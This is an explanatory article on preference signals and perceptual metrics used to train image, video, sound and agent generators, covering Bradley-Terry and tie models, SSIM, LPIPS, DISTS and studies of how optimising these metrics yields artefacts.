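# Preference signals for training generators of images, video, sound and agent behaviour

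## What a preference function is

A preference function is a rule that takes two outputs for the same task and gives the probability that the first is better. The outputs may be two pictures generated from the same description, two recordings of the same sentence, or two attempts by a software agent at the same task. Developers use preference functions to train generative models. The model produces several outputs, people or programs determine which are better, and an algorithm changes the model to produce more like those. The mathematics is much older. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of comparative judgement in 1927, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs in 1952. The Elo rating used in chess is based on a closely related model. Developers of chatbots later adopted the Bradley–Terry model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in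 which people choose between two answers and their choices guide the training.

The function is written $P(a \succ b \mid x)$, where $x is the task and $a$ and $b$ are the outputs. A value of ½ means that neither output is preferred. If every comparison must have a winner, then $P(a \succ b \mid x) + P(b \succ a \mid x) = 1$. The values can come from any source, such as a count of votes, a formula or a neural network.

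### Choices, models of choices, and training signals

The word "preference" covers three different things in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A person's choice is a single event. A viewer compares two pictures and picks the left one, and the choice is recorded as a 1 or a 0. The same viewer might pick the right one tomorrow.

A model of that choice is a function fitted to many such records. It gives a probability even for pairs that nobody has looked at.

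A training signal is any number or label used to update the generator, and it need not come from a person choosing between the outputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trained a translation model on "preference pairs" that no person had compared. The model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and the researchers scored them with BLEURT (an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one) and labelled the highest-scoring translation as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. Training uses such a label exactly as it would use a human vote, but whether it should depends on how well BLEURT scores match what readers of translations want.

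### Forced choice

The classic way to collect choices is the two-alternative forced-choice experiment, a pairwise method in which an observer sees two test images and must pick the better one. The usual alternative is rating, a pointwise method in which an observer scores each image on its own, typically on a five-point scale from Bad to Excellent. Experimenters then average each image's scores over many observers into a mean opinion score.

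*Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists four problems with ratings. Observers understand the categories differently, so the experimenter needs many observers. An observer who has rated one picture Excellent cannot rate a later, better picture any higher. The step from Poor to Fair may not look as large as the step from Good to Excellent. And a difference of 0.3 in mean opinion score, for example, has no meaning in itself. A forced choice avoids all four problems, because a gap in quality translates directly into the share of people who pick the better image. The paper's unit is the gap at which 75% of people pick the better image. It equates this with one just-noticeable difference, where half the observers see the difference, the other half guess, and half of the guessers are right.

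Ratings also move over time. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, point to drift, where a rater's scale shifts during the session, and to anchoring, where the first few items fix the scale for the rest. They built a tool that asked only for comparisons. A user looked for one target material among 38 by repeatedly clicking whichever of two rendered images looked more like it. When an algorithm chose the new image for its expected improvement over the current favourite, users needed 8.6 clicks on average, against 18.4 when the new image was random. So bare choices carry enough information to steer a search through images, at least a small one with five test subjects. (The study had no rating condition, so it doesn't show that ratings would have done worse.)

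A direct test of the two formats gave more mixed results. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026, written in 2022), Ou, Mayer and colleagues gave each of 360 people one of six interfaces for tuning either the colours of photographs or the summaries of news articles. The pairwise interface let people declare indifference, so it was not strictly a forced choice. For photographs, people decided faster per round with two options than with a rating slider. For text, there was no significant difference per round. Slider users went through more rounds before stopping in both tasks, but the two interfaces ran on different optimisation algorithms, so this difference may not come from the interface alone. Ou and colleagues prefer listwise interfaces to either format, because users can place several outputs in order and mark how far apart they are.

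There is therefore a good case for comparisons, but it has limits. One forced choice gives at most one bit of information, and almost none when the two images are nearly equal. On the scale of Men and colleagues, a gap of a tenth of a just-noticeable difference means that about 52.7% of people pick the better image. Roughly 1,400 choices are needed before that edge equals twice the standard error of pure guessing, compared with 16 for a full just-noticeable difference. Very large gaps are also a problem, because when everyone picks the same image, the votes no longer show how much better it is.

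### From scores to probabilities

Thurstone supposed that the same stimulus makes a slightly different impression each time. Output $a$ has a fixed score $s_a$, and on any one viewing the observer perceives $s_a$ plus random noise $\varepsilon_a$. The observer picks whichever output happens to come out higher. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ on each output,

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_a - s_b}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right),$$

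where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same story with noise of a different shape. Let $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$ be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative distribution $F(z) = \exp(-e^{-z})$, and write $d = s_a - s_b$. Output $a$ wins when $\varepsilon_b < \varepsilon_a + d$. For a given $\varepsilon_a = z$ the chance of that is $F(z+d)$, and averaging over $z$ gives

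$$P(a \succ b) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(z+d)}\right) e^{-z} \exp\!\left(-e^{-z}\right) dz .$$

Substituting $u = e^{-z}$ reduces this to $\int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}\,du$, and so

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}} = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}} .$$

The middle expression is the logistic function of the score difference, usually written $\sigma(s_a - s_b)$. In the last expression, each output has a positive strength $e^{s}$, and its chance of winning is that strength divided by the sum of both strengths.

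If two outputs have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the first output wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 1/1.449 \approx 0.69$. The second wins the other 31% of the time. If these probabilities are exactly right, even a perfect model of the raters would agree with an individual vote on this pair only 69% of the time, so 69% is the highest accuracy possible on such pairs and doesn't indicate a poor model.

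The 69% also has two possible meanings, which the formula cannot distinguish. It could mean that 69% of annotators consistently prefer the first output, or that every annotator wavers and chooses it 69% of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula by assuming that each annotator is consistent and that the randomness comes from which annotator answers. Assuming that every annotator wavers gives the same formula.

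In a league table of models, each model appears in thousands of comparisons, so its score can be estimated directly from the results. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous language models, with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In training data, each output typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little to estimate its score in the same way. Developers instead fit a reward model, which scores or compares outputs to provide a training signal. The usual kind is pointwise, meaning that it takes a task $x$ and one output $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. It learns from pairwise judgements by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$ over pairs in which people chose $a$ over $b$, which pushes the score of $a$ above that of $b$.

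### Elo gaps and ties

Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores in another unit. For a rating gap of $\Delta$ points,

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}, \qquad \Delta = 400 \log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P} .$$

One unit of Bradley–Terry score equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, Elo points. The last column of the table gives the Thurstone gap in just-noticeable differences for the same win rate.

| Win rate | Bradley–Terry gap | Elo gap | Just-noticeable differences |
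| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | 0.38 |
| 69% | 0.80 | 139 | 0.74 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 | 1.90 |

A lead of 70 Elo points on a leaderboard of image generators thus means that the leader loses four comparisons in ten.

All of this presumes a winner, and real raters often have no preference. The quick fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Chatbot Arena did according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Two older models treat the tie as an outcome of its own. In Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold $\alpha$, so that

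$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(b \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \alpha),$$

and the tie takes the remaining probability. Davidson's model, from 1970, makes ties proportional to the geometric mean of the strengths $\lambda = e^{s}$:

$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \lambda_b + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_a \lambda_b}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_a \lambda_b}}{\lambda_a + \lambda_b + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_a \lambda_b}} .$$

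Chen and colleagues set the free parameter in each model so that two equal outputs tie half the time ($\alpha = \ln 3$ and $\nu = 1$). With these settings and the earlier scores, Rao and Kupper's model gives 43% wins, 13% losses and 44% ties, and Davidson's gives 36%, 16% and 48%. When ties are excluded, the first output wins 77% of comparisons under Rao and Kupper's model, while Davidson's keeps the original 69%. Applying the half-a-win shortcut to Davidson's figures gives a win rate of 60%, which keeps the outputs in the same order but halves the score gap from 0.8 to 0.4. This fits the judgement in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* that the shortcut can work well for estimating strengths but is unsuitable for estimating probabilities.

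Training pipelines often discard ties, and Chen and colleagues found a reason for doing so. Translation and summarisation got worse when they added near-equal pairs to the training data and labelled one side of each pair as the winner. The decline disappeared when they labelled the same pairs as ties and used either of the two tie models.

### What a single score cannot represent

Suppose people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. Scores that reproduce this would need $s_a > s_b > s_c > s_a$, which is impossible. Such a cycle can arise even when each rater is consistent. For example, one rater might rank three pictures $a, b, c$ for sharpness, another $b, c, a$ for colour, and a third $c, a, b$ for faithfulness to the description. The majority preferences then form a cycle, with each pair decided by two votes to one. *REBEL* (2024) gives two causes of cycles, pooling different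 groups of people and judging different pairs by different features. The second can produce a cycle in one person's preferences.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also show that, when at least three raters draw their rankings from a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of outputs grows. Scores may still be useful, because a single cycle among thousands of outputs is enough to satisfy the theorem, and it may be among mediocre outputs that training will discard anyway. The theorem doesn't establish how often cycles occur among the best candidates, which has to be measured.

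The Bradley–Terry formula requires log-odds to add up, which is a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If $a$ beats $b$ 69% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 69% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.8 each and sum to 1.6, so $a$ must beat $c$ 83% of the time. If people choose $a$ over $c$ only 60% of the time, a scalar score can still put the three in the right order, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all three percentages. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a part that scores explain and a cyclic remainder, which can be present even when the ranking is transitive.

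A pairwise model avoids these limits by taking both outputs as input, as the preference model in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does. A compact version, used in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives each output a vector and computes the advantage of $a$ over $b$ with a formula that changes sign when $a$ and $b$ are swapped. Three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, then form a cycle in which each output beats the next. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) objects that a model that must read both outputs together needs a number of calls that grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ranking 16 images takes 16 calls to a pointwise model and 120 to a pairwise one.

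Comparisons also leave the zero of the scale undetermined. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 69% as 1.2 and 0.4, so statisticians have to set the zero by convention, for instance by making all scores sum to zero. A high score therefore means only that an output beats the others in the pool, which may all be bad. If raters only compare outputs for the same task, each task has its own arbitrary zero, and the votes can't be used to compare a portrait's score with a street scene's.

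The unit of the preference score is arbitrary, like its zero. Comparisons determine the gap between two scores relative to the raters' noise, and the Bradley–Terry formula sets the scale of that noise to one. If the raters grow tired and careless, the fitted gaps shrink even though the pictures have not changed.

### What changes when the output is not text

Text changes by whole words, but an image or a sound wave can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so two outputs can differ everywhere and still look or sound identical. Preference data for these media will therefore always contain near-ties. Men and colleagues packed up to 30 levels of one distortion into a span of three just-noticeable differences, and to get reliable choices between neighbouring levels they had to zoom in, exaggerate the artefacts or make the two versions flicker. These techniques made the measurement more sensitive,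 but they also meant that observers were judging flaws a viewer might never notice at normal size.

Many flaws in these media show themselves to the eye or ear before anyone can put them into words: a hand with wrong proportions, a voice that sounds slightly metallic, a walk in which the feet slide. A written list of requirements catches some of them. Often there is also no answer to check against, as there is for a sum or a computer program, because a request for a melancholy harbour at dusk has countless good results. (Agents are a partial exception, since a test can sometimes confirm that the flight is booked.)

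Generators also differ in how easily the likelihood of an output can be computed. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and the product is the likelihood of the whole text. Direct preference optimization, the method that Chen and colleagues extended, needs these likelihoods to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Many image, video and sound generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps. (Flow-matching models are closely related.) A vast number of noise paths can lead to much the same picture, and computing its exact likelihood would require summing over all of them, which is usually intractable. Update rules developed for text therefore need an approximation or a workaround.

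The base model is the generator before preference training. A trajectory is an agent's sequence of observations and actions, and a segment is part of a trajectory. Preference comparisons for agents use trajectories or segments instead of pictures or recordings. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but what its designers wanted it to measure stays the same or falls.

### Four questions to ask of a signal

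Two signals can both be called "preference" and disagree about every pair. A viewer who compares a photograph with its restored version may well find the restoration more attractive but a worse match to the original, so the winner depends on what the experimenter asked. Four questions define a signal: what is compared, against what, by whom or what, and in which respect. The answers for the experiments above are as follows.

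| Experiment | What | Against what | By whom or what | In which respect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men and colleagues | Two distorted versions of an image | Each other, with the original in view | Crowd workers | Similarity to the original |
| Brochu and colleagues | Two renderings of a material | Each other, with a target in view | One user | Resemblance to the target |
| Ou and colleagues, photographs | Two colour settings of a photograph | Each other | Online participants | Personal taste |
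| Chen and colleagues, translation | Two machine translations | A human translation | BLEURT | Closeness to the human translation |

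## Perceptual distortion: preferring the output closer to a reference

A perceptual distortion is a measured distance between an output and a reference, built to match how different the two look or sound to people. One rule turns it into a preference function. Given a reference $x$ and two outputs $a$ and $b$, prefer the output at the smaller distance:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(x,a) < d(x,b) \\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } d(x,a) = d(x,b) \\ 0 & \text{if } d(x,a) > d(x,b) \end{cases}$$

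A softer version treats $-d$ as a Bradley–Terry score and prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma\big((d(x,b)-d(x,a))/\tau\big)$, where $\tau$ sets how large a gap must be before the choice is nearly certain. The distance doesn't have to be a metric. For example, $d(x,a)$ can differ from $d(a,x)$, because only the order of the outputs by distance from $x$ matters.

The signal suits tasks with a known target, such as the original photograph in compression or the sharp frame in deblurring. (Sound has its own distances, discussed with speech and music.) Many of these distances are differentiable, so developers can skip the comparison and train a network to minimize $d$ directly, as several of the experiments below do.

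### Squared error

The simplest distance is the mean squared error. For images of $N$ pixel values,

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N (x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR}(x,y) = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)} .$$

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the same measurement in decibels, with higher values for closer images. Both formulas assume pixel values from 0 to 255.

Adding 10 to every pixel of a photograph, without clipping, produces a mean squared error of 100. Adding either +10 or −10 to each original pixel at random produces the same error, because every squared difference is still 100. Both versions have a PSNR of 28.1 dB, so a preference function based on squared error ranks them equally. But a viewer would prefer the brightened version, which looks almost unchanged, to the other, which has visible grain all over it.

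Squared error has another fault that only shows up in training. Suppose a network has to restore a blurred edge, and one pixel was equally likely to be 0 or 200. A guess of 0 is right half the time and has a squared error of 40,000 the other half, for an average of 20,000. A guess of 100 is never right, but its squared error is always 10,000. The network therefore learns to output grey, and doing this across a whole image makes it blurry.

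### SSIM: comparing small windows

The structural similarity index (SSIM), from 2004, compares summary statistics in small windows of the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two windows. The constants, usually $C_1 = 6.5$ and $C_2 = 58.5$, keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The left factor compares brightness, and the right factor compares contrast and pattern together. Identical windows score 1, and the score of an image is the average over its windows. The corresponding distance is $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$.

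In a window with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, adding 10 to every pixel gives an SSIM of 0.995. Random noise of ±10 adds 100 to the variance and barely changes the covariance, so SSIM falls to 0.90. In a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 2, the same noise lowers SSIM to 0.40. This matches human perception, since people see grain far more easily in a smooth area than in a busy one.

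However, SSIM compares pixels at fixed positions. If a pattern of alternating light and dark columns, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, the covariance between the original and the shifted copy is negative. When the pixel values have a standard deviation of 20, SSIM drops to −0.86, although a viewer would struggle to tell the two patterns apart.

### LPIPS and DISTS: comparing features

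A neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs computes intermediate features on the way to its answer, such as responses to edges, textures and parts of objects. By 2018 developers were already using distances between such features to train image generators, without much evidence that these distances matched human judgement. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested the idea and fitted a version of it to human votes. They called the result LPIPS, for learned perceptual image patch similarity:

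$$d(x,y) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\right) \right\|_2^2 .$$

The metric passes both images through the network. Each chosen layer $l$ produces a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions, with a list of channel values at each position. The metric scales each list to length one, which gives $\hat f$. At each position, it subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each channel by a weight $w_l$, and takes the squared length. It then averages the squared lengths over positions and sums the averages over layers. With all weights equal to one, this is the cosine distance up to a constant factor.

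Only the weights are fitted to people's choices. AlexNet, a small recognition network, has 1,152 of them, and the rest of the network stays unchanged. During fitting, another small network takes the two distances $d(x,a)$ and $d(x,b)$ and returns the probability that a person picks $a$, so it is a preference function. About half of the fitted weights were zero.

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity), from 2020, also compares features but relaxes the demand that they line up. For channel $j$ of layer $i$ it computes two quantities of the same form as the factors of SSIM. A texture term $l_{ij}$ compares the channel's mean over the whole image, and a structure term $s_{ij}$ compares the two feature maps position by position:

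$$d(x,y) = 1 - \sum_{i,j} \left(\alpha_{ij}\, l_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\, s_{ij}\right),$$

with weights that add up to one. Now replace a lawn in a photograph with a different stretch of the same lawn. No blade of grass is where it was, so squared error is large and the structure terms fall. The average response of each grass-sensitive channel barely changes, so the texture terms stay close to one. DISTS therefore gives resampled grass a small distance as long as the texture terms carry enough of the weight.

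### How well the distances matched human votes in 2018

To fit and test LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 forced-choice judgements. Crowd workers compared two altered versions of a 64×64-pixel patch with the original and picked the closer one, taking about three seconds per judgement. Some alterations were ordinary edits such as noise, blur, warping and JPEG compression, alone or in pairs. Others came from 96 small networks, trained just long enough to produce typical network artefacts. A separate test set contained outputs from real programs that enlarge images, interpolate video frames, remove blur or add colour.

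Workers in a forced-choice test can choose what to attend to, so their votes depend partly on strategy. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran a just-noticeable-difference test, which asks a question with a correct answer. Workers saw a reference patch for one second, a blank for a quarter of a second and a second patch for one second, then answered whether the two patches were the same. A good distance should be small for pairs that people mistake for identical. Methods that did well on the forced choices also did well on this test, with a correlation of 0.93 across methods.

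The table gives each distance's percentage agreement with the votes. If four of five people picked the same patch, a distance that also picks it scores 80, and random guessing scores 50 on average.

| Distance | Artificial distortions | Outputs of real programs | All six test sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
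| AlexNet, equal weights | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet, fitted weights (LPIPS) | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, whole network retrained on votes | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Human | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

SSIM did no better than squared error, partly because many of the distortions moved pixels. Most of the gain came from features a network had learned for another purpose, and fitting the weights to votes added about a point. Retraining all of AlexNet on the votes improved results on the artificial distortions but hurt them on the output of real programs, where it did worse than the version with no fitting. So fitting a distance more closely to votes on one set of images made it worse on another, even before anyone optimised against it.

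A distance can score higher than the human row, although that row is usually read as a ceiling. If a share $p$ of people pick one patch, Zhang and colleagues give a human rater an expected score of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For a four-to-one vote that is 68%, while a distance that always picks the majority's choice gets 80%. On these test sets such a distance could score up to 85% overall. The human figure also looks too high for a single rater. If $p$ is the share among the five recorded votes, as the description suggests, the formula compares a vote with itself one time in five. Without those self-comparisons, two different people agreed about 67% of the time overall and 62% of the time on the outputs of real programs. LPIPS, at 69.8% and 65.3%, predicted a person's vote better than another person's vote did. A distance could still improve on LPIPS, but on many of these pairs people shared little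 preference for it to predict.

### What happened when researchers optimised the distances

How well a distance agrees with votes on existing images is a poor guide to how it will behave as a training target. Ding, Ma and colleagues, who developed DISTS, tested this in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2020). They first took a reference $x$ and a starting image, either random noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of $x$, and adjusted the starting image's pixels to make its distance from $x$ as small as possible. This should have been trivial, since the distance had access to the reference and the ideal result was $x$ itself.

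An optimiser altered an image to improve its score on each of 17 metrics. The score improved a great deal in every case. With some metrics, including DISTS and MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several resolutions), the optimiser returned to the reference. With many others, it ended at an image that looked worse than the one it had started from.

This happens because these metrics map many different images to the same internal representation. For example, if a metric compares only the differences between neighbouring pixels, adding 50 to every pixel leaves the image at distance zero from the original, so the optimisation does not correct the added brightness. Real metrics discard more complicated information, but they also give perfect or nearly perfect scores to a large set of images, only some of which look like the reference. (Ding and colleagues call these mappings surjective,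 but the problem is that they are not one-to-one.) Starting from the JPEG copy gave better results than starting from noise because the copy already had roughly the right brightness in each region. Ordinary test images may not reveal this weakness, because few of them are bad images with good scores, but an optimiser searches for low distances and can reach such images.

The main experiment was closer to practice. Ding and colleagues chose 11 metrics and used each to train networks for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging images fourfold, and compressing images to at most a quarter of a bit per pixel. Each of the 44 networks was first trained on mean absolute error (MAE), the average of $|x_i - y_i|$, and then on its own metric. To check that the optimisation had worked, they scored every network's output with every metric. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a metric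 scored best on that metric.

Then 25 people compared the outputs in pairs, with the reference in the middle, and chose the one with better quality. There were 4,400 pairs from 20 test photographs, and at least five people judged each. Ding and colleagues converted the choices to Bradley–Terry scores, with these results at the top:

| Task | Highest-ranked training metrics | Difference between the two |
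| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing noise | MS-SSIM and MAE | Not significant |
| Removing blur | DISTS and LPIPS | Not significant |
| Enlarging | DISTS, then LPIPS | Significant |
| Compression | DISTS and LPIPS | Not significant |

MAE, the crudest of the eleven metrics, beat many of the others. MS-SSIM was not significantly better than MAE on any of the four tasks, although MS-SSIM matches human ratings on the standard image databases far better than MAE does.

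In this study, a metric's score on TID2013, a collection of 3,000 distorted images with human ratings, was a poor guide to its value for training. Ding and colleagues measured rank correlations with those ratings for ten of the metrics. VSI, a metric built on edges, colour and visual salience, scored highest at 0.89, and LPIPS was second from the bottom at 0.67. Yet networks trained on VSI produced images full of ringing (false ripples beside edges), while networks trained on LPIPS were among the best on three tasks.

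Each family of metrics left its own kind of damage. MAE, MS-SSIM and NLPD (a model of early vision) gave blur, for the reason worked out above for squared error. FSIM, VSI and GMSD depend heavily on edge strength, and their networks produced ringing with the right edge statistics. VIF, which estimates how much of the reference's information survives, led to exaggerated contrast. MAD, a model of how viewers notice faults, led to scattered white dots. LPIPS and DISTS had a weakness too: when removing noise, their networks sometimes left it in smooth areas, where it passed for texture. That is why the smoother results won that task. (Looking realistic and staying close to the original can conflict in principle, which the next section takes up.)

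Ding and colleagues designed DISTS themselves, which could have favoured it in their comparison. But this can't explain the general result, because LPIPS came from another group and did nearly as well. The judges were young people with some background in image processing. The faults could also change with other networks or training methods, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

### Raising the score of a picture that was already good

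DISTS and LPIPS did well in that study, but they were still vulnerable to reward hacking. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained small networks to alter an image just before JPEG compression. Each network's only objective was to improve a chosen metric's score for the compressed image, measured against the untouched original. The researchers then showed 531 people pairs of compressed images, one altered before compression and one not.

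| Metric the network optimised | Metric scored the altered image higher | People chose the altered image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |

HaarPSI compares images through wavelets, which split a picture into details of different sizes. For all four metrics, most people preferred the image that the network had not changed, but the study used only "several" image pairs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

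DISTS worked as a target for Ding and colleagues but failed here, plausibly because the preprocessing network had much less room to improve the picture. A network that removes blur has missing detail to restore, so it can lower the distance a long way while also improving the picture. The preprocessing network started from the original photograph, so more of the available gain lay in the metric's blind spots.

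Siniukov and colleagues point out that the developers of libaom, an encoder for the AV1 video format, had already added an option that tunes its output for VMAF, a video-quality metric. In the developers' tests, preprocessing cut the bitrate by 38% at an equal VMAF score. Someone who compares encoders by VMAF alone would count that as better compression, so developers have an incentive to tune for the metric.

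Other metrics can sometimes reveal that a preprocessing network has gamed its target metric. PSNR and SSIM usually fell when the network raised one of the four target metrics, and Siniukov and colleagues found them the best at detecting this manipulation. However, DISTS did not fall when the network optimised LPIPS, possibly because both metrics compare features from similar neural networks. A second metric is therefore a useful check only when its blind spots differ from those of the target metric.

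### How these metrics fare in recent tests

LPIPS and DISTS are still standard baselines for new metrics. Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, tested them on three collections of human judgements: the forced choices from the LPIPS study, the PieAPP set of natural scenes with larger distortions, and PIPAL, which includes images restored by generative networks. PieAPP is also the name of a metric, a network trained directly on pairwise choices.

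| Metric | LPIPS study, agreement | PieAPP set, rank correlation | PIPAL, rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSIM | 60.3% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, fitted weights) | 68.7% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| DISTS | 68.3% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| PieAPP | 63.2% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| SUSS, best version | 64.3% | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No metric is best on every dataset. PieAPP leads on its own dataset and on PIPAL but trails LPIPS by more than five points on the LPIPS votes. Ding and colleagues criticised PieAPP, among other metrics, for mapping many images to one representation, and they left it out of their training experiment. On PIPAL, LPIPS and DISTS are only modestly better than the much older SSIM.

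Seidler and colleagues also repeated the recovery test on a small scale, minimising LPIPS to recover an original image from a distorted one. The final score was in the range that normally indicates invisible differences, but artefacts covered the picture. Their own metric, SUSS, gave cleaner reconstructions, although it agreed with human votes less well than LPIPS did on all three collections. The reconstructions are weak evidence for SUSS because they are a handful of examples from researchers promoting their own metric. The LPIPS result fits the earlier findings of Ding and colleagues and Siniukov and colleagues that a score which indicates nearly identical images under ordinary distortions may not do so after optimisation.

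Metrics are also weak at comparing two very good outputs. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, explain that developers usually calibrate metrics on ratings from awful to excellent, and that near the top of this range the scores bunch together and miss differences people can see. The JPEG standards committee is collecting finer judgements of high-quality images, with the zooming, amplification and flicker that Men and colleagues used, and has asked for new metrics for them. Mohammadi and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons in which metrics that worked on conventional compression often failed on the artefacts of neural compression. Because scores bunch together at high quality, a metric may give the weakest guidance for training once a generator is good.

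### Is a red circle closer to a red square or to a blue circle?

Zhang and colleagues asked in 2018 whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. People have at least two answers, because the square is closer in colour and the blue circle is closer in shape. This is awkward for every distance described so far, since each must produce a single result.

Squared error does give an answer, but an arbitrary one that depends on where the shapes sit on the canvas. Suppose the reference is a red circle 40 pixels across on a white canvas. A red square of the same width, centred on the same spot, differs from it only in the corners, about 343 pixels. A blue circle in the same place differs in all 1,257 pixels of the disc. Each differing pixel adds the same error, so the square is closer by a factor of 3.7. If the square moves to an empty part of the canvas, it differs from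 the reference in 2,857 pixels and the blue circle is closer, even though no colour or shape has changed.

LPIPS would give a more sensible score, but still only a single number. Zhang and colleagues used 64×64 patches partly to keep the problem small. Patches that size rarely contain a whole object, so raters seldom had to weigh an object's identity against its colour. That was reasonable for compression and blur, but it left open how people weigh the two in whole images.

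Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), a group that includes three of the LPIPS researchers, replied in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*. They trained a metric called TPIPS that takes two images and a written aspect $c$, such as "lighting" or "cat pose", and outputs a similarity $s(a, b \mid c)$. The user therefore has to specify the aspect, which the puzzle leaves out. The right answer to the puzzle is the square if the aspect is "colour" and the blue circle if it is "shape", though they did not test this exact pair.

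Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgements on some 24,000 sets of three generated images. For each named aspect, people picked the odd one out or answered that they couldn't tell. The model learns from this by treating the similarity of two images as evidence against the remaining one:

$$P(\text{image 1 is odd} \mid c) = \frac{e^{s_{23}/\tau}}{e^{s_{23}/\tau} + e^{s_{13}/\tau} + e^{s_{12}/\tau}} ,$$

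where $s_{23}$ is the similarity of images 2 and 3 in aspect $c$. The researchers fitted a vision-language model to the votes this way. They then tested it on new sets of three and on outputs from 17 image programs that had played no part in training, where people chose which of two outputs was closer to a reference in a named aspect. The figures are agreement with human votes, in per cent.

| Metric | Odd one out | Image editing | New camera views | 3D from one image | All program outputs |
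| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LPIPS | 46.2 | 62.2 | 96.9 | 65.9 | 69.5 |
| DreamSim | 50.5 | 63.7 | 96.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.4, scoring pairs | 55.5 | 67.0 | 96.8 | 71.3 | 73.7 |
| TPIPS | 64.7 | 72.5 | 96.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |

DreamSim, from 2023, is a single-number metric trained on human judgements of generated images with larger differences in content. Guessing scores 33% on the odd-one-out test and 50% on the others. The last column also includes pasting people into new backgrounds. Wang and colleagues put human agreement on the odd-one-out test at 67.5%, though their formula, like Zhang and colleagues', counts each vote as agreeing with itself.

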